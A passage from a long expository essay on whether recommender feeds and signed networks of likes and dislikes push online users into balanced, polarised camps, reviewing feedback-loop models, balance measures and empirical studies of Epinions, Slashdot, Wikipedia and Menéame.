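| SIGformer, the best competing system | 0.466 |
| SSC-Loop without editing | 0.484 |

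Editing the network helps, so the edited ties seem to contain some information about taste. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the guessed ties from that of the deletions, and much of the gain might come from removing misleading ties.

The share of balanced triads also rose, from 87.2 to 90.4 per cent. The check rejects ties that would create unbalanced triads, so a rise was very likely whether or not the guesses were right. Wang, Chen and Song nevertheless take the rise as a sign that the editing is "structurally meaningful". If the system deleted nothing and added only balanced triads, adding about a third as many triads as there were at the start would produce the whole increase.

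A stronger test would hide some known ties and check whether the system predicted their signs correctly. The Slashdot experiment hid ties, but the system had to predict only whether two users were linked, and both friends and foes counted as links.

### Whether a guess can come true

Predictions on a live site can influence users, unlike those in the Epinions experiment, which used old ratings. Suppose a site predicts that Ben and Eva are enemies and uses this to decide whose posts to show them. Ben then sees few of Eva's posts and rarely votes on them, so the site gets almost no evidence that its prediction was wrong. It continues to record them as enemies even though they have no relationship.

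A friendly guess is easier to correct than a hostile one. If the site records Ben and Eva as friends, it shows them each other's posts. They may start to upvote each other, partly because of the guess, or they may downvote each other, and the site can change the sign of their tie from positive to negative.

This difference would distort the site's records. Suppose the site records 100 pairs as friends and 100 as enemies, and 70 guesses in each group are right about how the pair would get on. The site shows the supposed friends to each other, and their reactions lead it to change the 30 wrong ties to hostile. It keeps the supposed enemies apart, so the 30 pairs who would have liked each other stay recorded as hostile. The records now show 130 hostile pairs when only 100 would really be hostile. A researcher who used them to measure polarisation would be measuring the software's assumptions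 as well as people's feelings.

Showing people some posts that the system doesn't expect them to like would uncover many of these mistakes. X's August code does something similar, but to give new writers a chance to find readers. It can lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place in a feed. This may occasionally connect two people whom the ordinary ranking would have kept apart.

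A false guess that two users are hostile could create real hostility only if the site brought them together. A ranking that rewards replies could do this if recorded hostility raised its estimate of the chance of an angry reply. Ben would then see Eva's most irritating posts, answer one of them, and confirm the guess. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes X's feed as predicting reactions directly, without relying on a signed network of its users, so this scenario remains hypothetical. It would require a system that combined SSC-Loop's way of guessing ties with X's way of counting replies.

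## What models of the feedback loop predict

A ranking formula takes people's tastes as given, but over months what people see may change what they like, and writers may change what they produce to suit their readers. Researchers have built mathematical models in which a recommender and its users change each other. Some of these models produce two opposed camps, as the third premise requires, but without the mechanism that balance theory describes.

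### One reader and a news feed

The simplest model has a single user. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, describe a reader whose opinion on one issue is a number from −1 to +1. The feed offers one article at a time, which is either for (+1) or against (−1). If *o* is the reader's opinion, *o*<sub>0</sub> the opinion they started with and *p* the article's position, each article changes the opinion to

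*o*<sub>new</sub> = α*o*<sub>0</sub> + β*o* + γ*p*

where the three weights add up to 1. The reader clicks with probability ½ + ½*op*, so agreeable articles get more clicks. The feed compares the share of clicks that each position has received. It shows the more successful position with probability 1 − ε and the other with probability ε.

Suppose Ana starts at +0.3, with α = γ = 0.15, β = 0.7 and ε = 0.05. In the long run, her feed settles on one position, and chance clicks at the beginning help to decide which. The formulas then give these averages:

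| Ana's feed | Her opinion | Articles she clicks on |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly for | +0.60 | 77% |
| Mostly against | −0.30 | 64% |
| Random | +0.15 | 50% |

The outcome in the second row can last even though it contradicts her original view. At −0.3 she clicks on 65 per cent of the articles against and 35 per cent of those for, so the feed doesn't switch. If a thousand people who had never heard of each other started out neutral, the feed would move about half of them to near +0.45 and half to near −0.45.

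Nobody in this model dislikes anybody, and even an article that Ana ignores moves her opinion towards it. There are two groups because there are two kinds of article. More randomness brings the groups closer together but reduces clicks. With ε = 0.25, the gap between the two possible opinions shrinks from 0.9 to 0.5, and the click rate on a feed of mostly "for" articles falls from 77 to 60 per cent.

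A model from Facebook researchers allows more than one dimension of taste. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, assume that people like an item slightly more often than the system predicts if its predicted score is positive, and slightly less often if it is negative. The system corrects its estimate, the user drifts a little further, and the cycle repeats. The estimated strength of the user's taste grows at every step unless it starts at complete indifference, where it stays. This could make each user more extreme, but the proof concerns one user at a time and doesn't limit how many different extremes there are.

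### Users and creators who adapt to each other

The result closest to the balance theorem comes from a model in which content creators also adapt. *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2024) represents each user's taste and each creator's style as a direction in a space with any number of dimensions, as in matrix factorisation. As before, users like content within 90 degrees of their own direction and dislike the rest.

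At each step the recommender shows every user one creator, usually favouring those the user is likely to enjoy. A setting called β controls how strongly it favours them, and at β = 0 the choice is random. If *u* is the user's direction and *v* the creator's, the user's direction becomes

*u* + η<sub>u</sub> *f*(*v*, *u*) *v*

rescaled to length one. The number η<sub>u</sub> sets the speed of change, and *f* is positive if the user likes the content and negative if not. Users therefore move towards what they like and away from what they dislike. Creators follow a similar rule. They move towards the members of their current audience who like them and away from those who don't.

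Suppose Ana is at 0 degrees, sees a creator at 60 degrees, and is the creator's only viewer. If both speeds are 0.1 and *f* is the cosine of the angle between Ana and the creator, Ana moves 2.4 degrees towards the creator and the creator moves 4.7 degrees towards her. If the creator starts at 120 degrees instead, each moves as far as before, but away from the other. The angle between them grows to about 127 degrees and can keep growing until they are exact opposites.

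Lin and colleagues proved that, from almost any starting point and in any number of dimensions, all users and creators end up arbitrarily close to one direction or its exact opposite. The proof assumes that every creator always has at least some minimum chance of being shown to every user, and that the updates are not too fast.

There can't be a third group because moving away from a creator's direction is the same as moving towards its opposite. Each direction is one end of a line through the centre of the space. Ana's line turns towards a creator's line whether she likes or dislikes the creator. Eventually all the lines coincide, leaving only two possible directions, one at each end of the shared line.

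The proof has three steps. First, once everyone is close to one end or the other of a single line, they stay there. Second, from almost any other state, some finite sequence of recommendations leads to such a state. Third, because each recommendation in the sequence has a positive chance of being made, such a sequence will eventually occur, just as someone who keeps tossing a coin will eventually get a hundred heads in a row.

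"Eventually" could mean a very long time. For 50 creators and 100 users at β = 1, the proof guarantees only about a one in 10<sup>257</sup> chance of a single step of the right sequence. The evidence that polarisation happens at a realistic speed comes from simulations, where a thousand steps were enough at that setting. Lin and colleagues also found that polarisation weakened when some of a user's features, such as age, could not change. They suggest this is one reason real systems are less polarised than the theorem implies.

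Like the balance theorem, this one allows one of the two groups to be empty. In the simulations at β = 1, however, the groups were of similar size. The average distance between two creators was 1.00, and since creators are 0 apart at the same end and 2 apart at opposite ends, about half of all pairs must have been at opposite ends.

### Why variety can fail and a narrow feed can prevent the split

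A common remedy for a one-sided feed is to mix in random content. In this model, this mixing guarantees every creator a chance of reaching every user, which is the condition the theorem requires. Another remedy gives a bonus to creators who differ from those the user has seen recently. The bonus leaves the update rules unchanged, and in simulations that started from real film ratings, a larger bonus led to more polarisation.

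Variety has this effect for two reasons. It gives different creators similar audiences, so the same people pull those creators in the same directions. It also shows users more of what they dislike, which pushes them towards the opposite end. The previous section suggested showing people some posts they aren't expected to like, to correct false guesses about who is hostile to whom, but here that practice helps to create two camps.

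Showing each user only the *k* best-matching creators can prevent the split. Suppose 50 creators form ten tight groups of five, each with its own audience, and *k* is 5. Each user then sees only the five creators in their own group, so no influence passes between groups and all ten persist. With *n* creators, up to *n*/*k* groups (rounded down) can last.

The simulations used 50 creators in ten dimensions. The polarisation score below is the average absolute cosine between two creators' directions. It is 1 if all creators are on one line, whether they are together at one end or split between both.

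| What the feed may show (β = 1) | Average distance between creators | Polarisation score |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 creators | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The 25 best matches | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| The 10 best matches | 1.17 | 0.50 |
| The 5 best matches | 1.31 | 0.35 |
| The single best match | 1.40 | 0.27 |
| Anyone the user is predicted to like | 0.13 | 0.97 |
| Anyone within 45 degrees of the user | 1.38 | 0.30 |

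Fifty creators pointing in random directions would score about 0.27, so a feed that shows only the best match leaves creators as varied as they were at the start. But with *k* at 10 or below, the range of content recommended to each user fell to practically zero.

The row for creators the user is predicted to like matters most for the argument about dislikes. Its high polarisation score and small distance mean that nearly everyone ended up at the same end. When the feed removes all content users would dislike, only attraction remains, which draws people together. More than one group could survive in principle, up to the number of dimensions plus one, but the simulations rarely reached such states at this setting.

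In this model, a broad feed that hides disliked content tends to make everyone alike, while a narrow one tends to preserve many separate groups. A broad feed that keeps showing people content they dislike, perhaps because it counts their angry replies as engagement, drives them into two opposed camps.

All of this assumes that disliked content repels people, which is uncertain. Lin and colleagues support the assumption by citing an earlier theoretical paper. Rossi and colleagues instead assume that every article attracts people, and cite experiments in which people's opinions were closer together after a discussion than before. If disliked content doesn't repel people, showing them more of it would not create the second camp.

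### Two camps without triads

The end state of Lin and colleagues' model looks exactly like a balanced network if two people count as friends when their directions are less than 90 degrees apart and as enemies when they are further apart. The camps are the same as with one-dimensional taste, except that here the feedback loop has produced the single dimension.

Triads play no part in producing this polarisation. Users respond only to creators, and creators only to users, so the network of their reactions has no ties between two users or between two creators. It therefore contains no triads, and its shortest possible cycles have four members.

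Polarisation doesn't require longer cycles either. Lin and colleagues begin their proof with a single creator whom the recommender shows to every user. The network is then a star, which has no cycles and is balanced whatever its signs. The users still move until each is completely for or completely against the creator. Under the conditions of the theorem, no user switches between liking and disliking the creator, so a researcher who measured only balance would see no change as mild preferences became total.

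### Explicit dislikes of fixed content

In *When Algorithms Mirror Minds*, Tang, Huang and Sang (2025) keep the content fixed and let users like or dislike each recommended item. A like moves the user's taste towards the item's category, and a dislike moves it away. Users may also have friends, whose tastes can influence what the system recommends, but the model has no hostile ties.

Tang, Huang and Sang prove that, under certain conditions, recommendations lose variety, and that two users become more alike if both like or both dislike the largest category strongly enough. In the simplified version of their model that they analyse, each round multiplies a user's feeling about a category by a factor that grows with the number of items in it. Suppose the factors are 1.06 for a category with 60 per cent of the items and 1.04 for one with 40 per cent. A user who starts out liking the smaller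 category three times as much as the larger will like the larger more than twice as much as the smaller after 100 rounds.

The same arithmetic makes dislike of the larger category grow too, so two users with strong opposite feelings about it move apart. The process can make users more alike or split them into two camps, depending on whether they start with the same feelings about that category. This resembles the gradual model of balance, where the pattern that starts out strongest takes over, but here the pattern comes from the catalogue rather than from people's relationships.

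In simulations based on the review sites Ciao and Epinions, users formed local clusters. Counting dislikes about 4 per cent more heavily than likes made recommendations roughly 6 per cent more varied on both sites, but slightly less accurate. It also reduced a measure of overall polarisation by 5 per cent on Ciao and 1 per cent on Epinions. In this model, dislikes mildly protect against polarisation because they slow the growth of existing favourites.

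### Recommending people

Some recommenders suggest contacts as well as content. In the model by Franco and colleagues, each user in turn accepts one suggested contact and drops an existing one at random. Opinions on a single topic then fade slightly and shift in the direction of the user's contacts. All ties are friendly, and contacts never repel.

The system suggests people based on similar opinions, shared contacts or a mixture of the two. Santos, Lelkes and Levin had published the version with only shared contacts in 2021. Another setting controls how strongly similarity counts. If a strength of 1 makes someone 1 unit away in opinion four times as likely to be suggested as someone 4 units away, a strength of 3 makes them 64 times as likely.

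With random suggestions, everyone ends up on the same side of the issue. When the recommender relies strongly on similar opinions, people split into two groups of roughly equal size with no ties between them. When it relies strongly on shared contacts, one large majority forms, along with many small communities that hold the opposite view. The version that introduces friends of friends, and so creates triads directly, therefore ends further from two equal camps than the version that matches people by opinion.

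Opinion-based suggestions lead to two groups in the model because, with the settings that Franco and colleagues used, a group whose members agree can settle only near an opinion of +10 or −10. The resulting network is balanced, but only because it has no negative ties.

When Franco and colleagues added a weak preference for shared contacts to a system that relied mostly on similar opinions, the network stayed connected and opinions became less extreme.

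*Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) models a recommender that uses friendships to choose content. It extends the framework of Lin and colleagues by letting users influence one another, and it removes the repulsion. Users and creators also stay partly attached to their original opinions. When an ordinary recommender shows people the creators closest to their own opinion, users gather in clusters around creators. Several clusters can form because nothing pushes people towards a single line.

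The alternative recommender's target is the average opinion of everyone within *d* steps of the user in the social network. Suppose Ana's opinion is 0.8, Ben's is 0.2 and Carla's is −0.7, and Ben is friends with Ana and Carla, who aren't friends with each other. With *d* = 1, the target is 0.5 for Ana, 0.1 for Ben and −0.25 for Carla. With *d* = 2, it is 0.1 for all three. In a simulation with 600 users and 50 creators, *d* = 6 broke up the clusters but gave people content far from their tastes, while *d* = 3 removed much of the clustering and kept satisfaction high.

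Tang, Huang and Sang found the opposite on Ciao, where relying more on friends' tastes increased overall polarisation. This may be because their system used only immediate friends, who tend to belong to the same cluster, whereas averaging over three steps also includes people from other clusters. Neither system represents hostile ties. If Ana and Carla were enemies but the network recorded them as contacts, the recommender of Schüepp and colleagues would average their opinions as if they were friends.

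### Sorting and platform structure

In *How digital media drive affective polarization through partisan sorting*, Törnberg (2022) offers a rival account that places less weight on ranking. He argues that social media polarise people by connecting them with others far away, rather than by isolating them. In his model, contact makes individuals more alike, yet society still becomes polarised.

*Social media polarize politics for a different reason than you might think*, a University of Amsterdam press release reprinted by India Education Diary, explains this with an American example. When people mostly meet their neighbours, a Republican in Mississippi may have more in common with a Mississippi Democrat than with a Texas Republican. Regional differences then cut across party differences, so people who oppose each other on one matter are allies on another. When contact is no longer local, regional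 differences weaken and more identities and tastes line up with party.

An essay from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2023) describes this process as "dimensionality reduction". Reducing dimensions can increase balance. Suppose people differ on party, region and religion, each split evenly and independently, and two people are friends if they match on at least two of the three. Then 62.5 per cent of triads are balanced. If region and religion come to follow party exactly, only one dimension is left and the share rises to 100 per cent, even if nobody takes a friend's side in a dispute.

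In both Törnberg's model and that of Lin and colleagues, local or narrow contact preserves many small differences, while wide contact replaces them with one large difference. In Törnberg's model, this can happen even when every contact makes people more alike, whereas the model of Lin and colleagues requires dislike to push people apart.

The other rival account comes from Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?* They simulated a small platform with 500 users, each played by a large language model with a personality based on American survey data. The users could write posts, repost and follow one another, but could not dislike anything. They still formed party groups, and about 92 per cent of follower ties stayed within them. This corresponds to a score of −0.84 on an index that runs from −1 (all ties within groups) to +1 (all ties between groups).

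Larooij and Törnberg conclude that echo chambers can form without a recommendation algorithm. Their basic platform did have a simple one, which filled half of each timeline with widely reposted posts from accounts the user didn't follow. A version that showed those posts in chronological order provides stronger evidence, because it did not reduce the separation between parties, even though it cut the largest following from about 203 users to 56. Showing people more posts from the other party made little difference. Favouring posts that scored well for empathy and reasoning helped most, but about 87 per cent of ties were still within groups.

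These results suggest that people's choices about whom to follow can divide a network under almost any ranking, provided the simulated users choose as real ones would. That is doubtful, because a language model told to play a Republican may exaggerate how Republicans behave. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) offers some reassurance, reporting that 13,835 simulated users responded to extra news in their feeds much as people did in a comparable study. But that comparison covered engagement with news over a short period, not whom people choose to follow over a long one.

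### Where the number of groups comes from

The models differ most in what determines the number of groups:

| Model | What changes | Negative reactions | Usual end state | What sets the number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rossi and colleagues | One user's opinion, the feed | None beyond not clicking | One of two opinions | Two kinds of article |
| Lin and colleagues, broad feed | Users' tastes, creators' styles | Disliked content repels | Two opposed camps | A line has two ends |
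| Lin and colleagues, narrow feed | The same | Rarely arise | Many groups | How few creators each user sees |
| Tang, Huang and Sang | Users' tastes | Explicit dislikes of items | Similar users in local clusters | Categories and starting tastes |
| Franco and colleagues, by opinion | Contacts, opinions | None | Two separate groups | Two lasting opinions |
| Franco and colleagues, by shared contacts | Contacts, opinions | None | One majority, many small groups | Clusters of shared contacts |
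| Schüepp and colleagues, ordinary feed | Users' and creators' opinions | None | Several clusters | Where the creators are |
| Törnberg | Identities and tastes | Not needed | Two sides | Parties shared across regions |
| Larooij and Törnberg | Who follows whom | None | Party groups | Parties in the survey data |

In several rows, the model produces two groups because it starts with two of something. Lin and colleagues' result is the exception, since it yields at most two camps from any number of dimensions, so it best supports the idea that a recommender could move users towards a balanced state. But none of these models includes a hostile tie between two users or lets anyone react to a quarrel between two others, so they support the premise only in a form that doesn't need balance theory.

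Balance theory could still be useful if its predictions differ from those of the feedback loop. Suppose Ben's tastes are close to Ana's but his best friend is Carla, and the two women fall out. In Lin and colleagues' model, the posts Ben sees determine his side, so he will probably end up on Ana's. In the gradual model of balance, his friendship with Ana breaks down because it is the weaker one, and he sides with Carla. The predictions also differ if all votes are made private. This would weaken any pressure to take sides, but the loop between users and creators would continue as before, because the recommender would still receive every vote.

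## Whether online networks of likes and dislikes are balanced

Researchers have measured balance in large online networks for more than fifteen years, with some conflicting results. In 2011 Facchetti, Iacono and Altafini estimated the frustration index, the smallest number of ties whose signs must change to balance a network, and concluded that such networks were highly balanced. In 2014 Estrada and Benzi counted positive and negative round trips in networks of the same kind and concluded that they were poorly balanced. Much of the disagreement comes from the measures, which can give the same network very different scores.

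### One office, four scores

The friendly office of 100 people described earlier had a single quarrel. Suppose instead that 99 of its 4,950 ties are hostile (2 per cent), and that these quarrels fall on random pairs. Four common measures give the office these scores:

| Measure | Score | Perfect balance |
|---|---|---|
| Share of balanced triads | 94% | 100% |
| Share of positive cycles, all lengths | 51% | 100% |
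| Estrada and Benzi's walk index | 0.02 | 1 |
| Rescaled frustration index | 0.96 | 1 |

The frustration index is 99, because no division into two groups fits the ties better than keeping everyone together. Vaccario and colleagues describe a rescaled version, 1 − 2*L*/*m*, where *L* is the index and *m* is the number of ties.

The score for cycles is near the middle of its scale because most cycles in the office are long. A cycle that passes through nearly everyone includes about two quarrels on average, and the number is almost as likely to be odd as even. Vaccario and colleagues warn that any measure that weights all cycles equally tends towards the middle in this way.

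The walk index has a similar problem. A closed walk is a round trip that may visit the same person or cross the same tie more than once. Computers can count closed walks by multiplying matrices, whereas a large network has far too many cycles to list. If *Q<sub>k</sub>*<sup>+</sup> and *Q<sub>k</sub>*<sup>−</sup> are the numbers of positive and negative closed walks with *k* steps, and *Q<sub>k</sub>* is their total, the index is

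*K* = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> (*Q<sub>k</sub>*<sup>+</sup> − *Q<sub>k</sub>*<sup>−</sup>)/*k*! ÷ Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *Q<sub>k</sub>*/*k*!

Estrada and Benzi divide by *k*! to give short walks more weight. But each step of a walk through the office has 99 possible destinations, so each extra step multiplies the number of walks by about 99, and *k*! starts to grow faster than that only when walks reach 99 steps. The index therefore depends mainly on round trips of roughly 99 steps, and almost as many of these are negative as positive.

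People would not notice an inconsistency spread over 99 steps in a network. *On walks, cycles and polarization in signed networks* cites work by the psychologists Robert Zajonc and Eugene Burnstein, who showed that people remember more easily whether ties are positive or negative in shorter cycles. Newer walk-based measures let researchers choose how quickly a walk's weight falls as its length increases. This helps, but the choice affects the score.

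The share of balanced triads and the rescaled frustration index can differ even more than they did for the six users. Suppose two people dislike each other but have six friends in common, and those friends don't know one another. All six triads are unbalanced, so the share of balanced triads is zero. But changing the two people's dislike to a like would alone balance the whole network, so the rescaled frustration index is 0.85.

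Vaccario and colleagues liken triad counts to the view of an observer who sees only their local surroundings, and the frustration index to that of a planner who sees the whole network. Triad counts are therefore better evidence of whether Ben takes sides between Ana and Carla, while the frustration index better shows how close the whole site is to balance.

### Compared with what?

A network can have a high share of balanced triads just because most of its ties are friendly. In an office where 98 per cent of ties are friendly and the quarrels are random, we would expect 94 per cent of triads to be balanced. Researchers therefore compare a real network with a null model, a randomised version that keeps some of its features.

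A null model that randomises who is tied to whom, as well as the signs of the ties, usually has fewer triads than the real network. Vaccario and colleagues report that in one set of tests with such a model, all four kinds of triad appeared more often than expected by chance, which is not evidence for or against balance. It is more useful to keep the ties in place and shuffle only their signs.

Simple shuffling assumes that everyone is equally likely to have hostile ties, but some users quarrel with almost everybody. Suppose 15 per cent of a site's ties are hostile, but each tie among three argumentative users has a 60 per cent chance of being hostile. The expected chance that all three ties are hostile is about 0.3 per cent based on the site's average, but about 22 per cent based on the users' own records. If such trios were mutual enemies 10 per cent of the time, that would be far more often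 than simple shuffling predicts, but far less often than a null model that accounts for each user's record predicts.

The same reversal occurs in real social networks. According to Vaccario and colleagues, sets of three mutual enemies are more common than chance when the null model gives everyone the same expected mix of positive and negative ties, and less common than chance when it preserves each person's own mix. The first result fits weak balance and the second fits structural balance, so a claim about the number of camps can depend on how a study treats the users with the highest share of negative ties.

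### Epinions, Slashdot and Wikipedia

For a long time, most research on signed online networks used trust and distrust marks on Epinions, friend and foe marks on Slashdot, and Wikipedia editors' public votes for or against candidates for administrator. In all three, people judged other people rather than posts.

Leskovec, Huttenlocher and Kleinberg compared the networks with shuffled versions in *Signed Networks in Social Media*. The Epinions network had 119,217 users, Slashdot 82,144 and Wikipedia 7,118. The table shows the percentage of triads of each kind, with the percentage expected after shuffling in brackets:

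| Ties in the triad | Epinions | Slashdot | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three positive | 87.0 (62.1) | 84.0 (46.4) | 70.2 (48.9) |
| One positive, two negative | 7.1 (5.5) | 7.2 (11.9) | 20.7 (10.6) |
| Two positive, one negative | 5.2 (32.1) | 7.7 (40.6) | 8.0 (39.5) |
| Three negative | 0.7 (0.3) | 1.1 (1.2) | 1.1 (1.0) |

More than 90 per cent of triads were balanced in each network, compared with 58 to 68 per cent after shuffling. The clearest departure from chance was a shortage of triads in which two friends of the same person dislike each other, as Ben's do. Both versions of balance theory predict this. Only structural balance also predicts a shortage of triads of three mutual enemies, but Epinions and Wikipedia had slightly more of these than expected by chance.

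Slashdot looks different partly because of how the study counted triads. If two users had marked each other, the study counted their triads once for each link, so it could count the same three users up to eight times. Vaccario and colleagues recounted the data and found 579,565 distinct triads instead of 1,508,105. With the new count, triads with two or three negative links became more common than expected by chance, and Slashdot matched the other two networks.

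Most of the balanced triads in these networks are groups of three people who all get on. Among triads with at least one hostile tie, only 55 per cent were balanced on Epinions, 45 per cent on Slashdot and 69 per cent on Wikipedia. These figures are well above the 15 to 22 per cent that shuffling would produce, so the hostile ties follow a pattern. But Górski and colleagues measure local polarisation by the share of triads with two or three hostile ties, and that share was only about 8 per cent on Epinions and Slashdot and 22 per cent on Wikipedia, compared with about 76 per cent in the office split in half.

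These proportions also help to explain why Facchetti and colleagues found high balance. Only 15 per cent of the links on Epinions were negative. If all users are put in one group, only those links fail to fit, so the rescaled frustration index is at least 0.70 wherever the negative links fall. Moving a widely disliked user into a second group makes most of that user's negative links fit too. A network can therefore score highly because it has one large, friendly group and some widely disliked users.

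People may also avoid open hostility towards anyone who shares their friends. Leskovec and colleagues found that links between users with several contacts in common were more likely to be positive. The effect was strongest on Wikipedia, where votes were most visible. The researchers suggest that relationships "on display" face pressure to stay positive. This would reduce the number of unbalanced triads even if nobody took sides in a quarrel.

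### Friendship or status

A positive link doesn't always express friendship. When Ana marks Ben as a trusted reviewer, she may mean that he writes better reviews than she does. Leskovec and colleagues developed this idea into a theory of status, in which a positive link points to someone of higher standing than the person who made it, and a negative link to someone of lower standing.

Balance theory and status theory can make opposite predictions. Suppose Ana gives a positive link to Ben, and Ben gives one to Carla. If Carla then links to Ana, balance theory predicts a positive link, because Ana is a friend of Carla's friend. Status theory predicts a negative link, because Carla ranks above Ben and Ben ranks above Ana. In the data, negative links in this position were much more common than expected by chance.

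Counting the triads that fit each theory hardly separates balance from status. *Negative Link Prediction in Social Media* (2014) reports that 92.3 per cent of triads on Epinions fitted balance and 94.7 per cent fitted status, while the figures for Slashdot were 93.0 and 93.4 per cent. Status is also easier to satisfy. A triad violates it only if the links form a loop after each negative link is reversed and made positive. Random directions form a loop a quarter of the time, so three quarters of random triads fit.

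Leskovec and colleagues used a stricter test, based on the order in which users created links on Epinions. They looked at each new link whose sender and recipient both already had a link with the same third person. Each of the two older links could go in either direction and be positive or negative, which gives 16 combinations. For each combination, they compared how often the new links were positive with the rate expected from the links their senders usually gave, and then with the rate expected from the links their recipients usually received.

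| Theory | Correct, given the sender's habits | Correct, given the recipient's record |
|---|---|---|
| Status | 14 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Structural balance | 8 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Weak balance | 6 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

Weak balance makes no prediction in four of the situations. Both versions of balance theory did about as well as coin tosses.

The most common situation shows why status theory predicts ratings better. Suppose Carla has endorsed both Ana and Ben, and Ana then rates Ben. Carla's endorsement of Ben suggests that he is good, so Ana is more likely to rate him positively than she would a typical user. Carla's endorsement of Ana suggests that Ana is good too, so she is harder to impress than most of the people who rate Ben, and her rating is less likely to be positive than the ratings he usually gets. Both effects appear in the data, but balance theory predicts only that Ana and Ben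 will like each other.

Balance theory did better than status theory when Ana and Ben had both endorsed Carla, the case closest to Heider's original idea. Ana's link to Ben was then more likely to be positive than her links usually were, whereas status theory predicted the opposite.

Balance theory also did better where users returned links, although these made up only 3 to 5 per cent of the total. On Epinions, 97 per cent of replies to a positive link were positive, but so were 69 per cent of replies to a negative link, which balance theory doesn't predict. Distrusting a reviewer there was probably often a judgement about quality rather than a sign of hostility. On Menéame, however, people who consistently downvoted someone usually got downvotes back.

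In *Predicting Positive and Negative Links in Online Social Networks* (2010), the same researchers hid the sign of a link and tried to predict it from the signs of the links around it. For pairs with at least 25 contacts in common, they were right about 93 per cent of the time on Epinions and Slashdot and 80 per cent on Wikipedia. Guessing would have been right half the time on all three sites.

But one rule of structural balance, that the enemy of an enemy is a friend, failed in all three networks. When two people both had a negative tie with the same third person, this counted, if anything, slightly against a positive link between them. Without that rule there is no reason to expect only two camps, and the researchers found essentially no evidence that the networks divided into factions.

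### Menéame without a personalised feed

The Menéame study by Candellone and colleagues is more useful for the question about recommenders, because everyone on the site sees the same main page. Besides the 3.1 million votes on comments, they collected about 1.9 million votes on 47,887 stories. They sorted the stories with two topic-finding algorithms and kept only those on which both agreed.

| Topic | Story votes | Negative |
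|---|---|---|
| Russia–Ukraine war | 77,828 | 17% |
| General politics | 411,591 | 8% |
| Cryptocurrencies and technology | 26,533 | 8% |
| Crime | 73,465 | 6% |
| Inflation | 26,724 | 5% |
| Climate change | 41,847 | 5% |
| Public services | 85,154 | 4% |

General politics did not attract a higher share of downvotes than cryptocurrencies and technology. The figures may understate disapproval, because anyone can upvote a story but only registered users can downvote one, and the downvote button is labelled "Report".

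To look for camps, Candellone and colleagues used two methods to place users along a line according to their votes on one another's comments. The first, SHEEP, pulls users together if they mostly upvote each other and pushes them apart if they mostly downvote each other. The second, correspondence analysis, used only the positive ties.

On the war, both methods found two clusters of users, a larger one that opposed NATO and a smaller one that favoured arming Ukraine. Users in each camp voted mostly on their own side's comments, which they upvoted, and downvoted the other side's. A group of moderates belonged to neither camp. They upvoted the anti-NATO camp's comments but didn't downvote either side's.

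General politics was less divided. Users still formed two clusters when Candellone and colleagues used only positive ties, but adding the negative ties produced a single large cluster, with a few users far out on either side. Only the far left and the far right tended to downvote the opposite side, and the far left did so more.

A further test supports Cartwright and Harary's warning against treating a missing tie as a negative one. Candellone and colleagues reran SHEEP after adding a negative tie between every pair of users who had no tie. The result closely resembled the result from positive ties alone.

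The camps also depended on the subject. The researchers placed news outlets on a line using votes on their stories. The order closely matched a separate left–right ranking for stories about general politics (a correlation of 0.87), but not for stories about the war in Ukraine (0.38), where several left-leaning outlets were on the side strongly opposed to Russia. Two users could therefore be allies on domestic politics and opponents on the war, and combining all their votes in one network could hide both relationships.

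Candellone and colleagues show that hostile camps can exist on a site with no personalised recommender. Because the site lacks one, they attribute the polarisation entirely to users' preferences. But the main page ranks stories by votes, favouring those with many upvotes and few downvotes, so the majority's preferences affect what everyone sees. Users may also have formed their views elsewhere, including on personalised feeds.

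The study didn't compare the site with a similar one that had a personalised feed, so it can't show whether personalisation would have made the camps more or less hostile. The two camps over the war resemble the ones in the balance theorem, but the study didn't measure balanced triads or the frustration index, so it doesn't establish how balanced the network was.

Fraxanet and colleagues (2024) distinguish antagonism, the amount of hostility in a debate, from alignment, how closely that hostility follows the site's main division. They studied Birdwatch, Twitter's fact-checking community, and the forums of the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard*. Both had two large groups, but some issues on the newspaper's forums caused conflict that did not follow the main division. Similarly, Menéame's debate over Ukraine was its most hostile but matched the left–right division poorly. When heated arguments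 divide users along different lines, a site can be full of hostility without splitting into two stable camps.

### Snapshots and change

After reviewing studies of many kinds of network, Vaccario and colleagues judge that the evidence for balance is strongest for local triads and weakest for whole networks. They stress that much of this evidence is correlational. A network could also look balanced at one point in time because users' tastes vary along a single dimension, or because users stop reacting to people they dislike, so a balanced snapshot is not evidence that the network has moved towards balance.

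Comparing two dates doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose ties change sign independently of one another, at rates that keep 90 per cent of them friendly. About 76 per cent of triads are then balanced at any time, and as many triads become balanced as become unbalanced. Since there are about three times as many balanced triads as unbalanced ones, an unbalanced triad is about three times as likely to switch as a balanced one. A researcher might mistake this for a drive towards balance, even though the ties change regardless of which triads they belong to.

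Research on relations between countries shows that balance can persist without a tendency towards it. Vaccario and colleagues report that balanced triads of countries tend to last longer than unbalanced ones, especially since the Second World War. But they found little systematic tendency for unbalanced triads to break up or become balanced.

*Embedding-aware Polarization Management in Signed Networks* (Son, Han and Lee, 2026) reports that polarisation rose over time in all four online networks it examined, but neither of its two measures tests balance. Each snapshot also included every earlier tie, so old quarrels never disappeared from the data, and one of the measures can rise simply because a network gets bigger. As the paper defines that measure, adding a second, separate copy of a network would raise the score by 41 per cent, even though nobody had become more hostile.

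A proper test would follow the same pairs of users over time and compare the changes with those expected if each tie changed independently. It would also record whether each user had the chance to see the other's posts. Among the studies of online networks described here, the one that used the order of links on Epinions comes closest, although it followed the creation of links rather than changes in existing ones. It found that balance theory predicted the signs of new links about as well as a coin toss.

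## What audits and experiments on real feeds found

Voting records alone can't separate a feed's influence from what its users would have done anyway, but audits and field experiments come closer. An audit compares the posts a recommender chooses for someone with the posts a simpler rule would have chosen. A field experiment gives a random group of people a different feed and compares them with people who keep the usual one.

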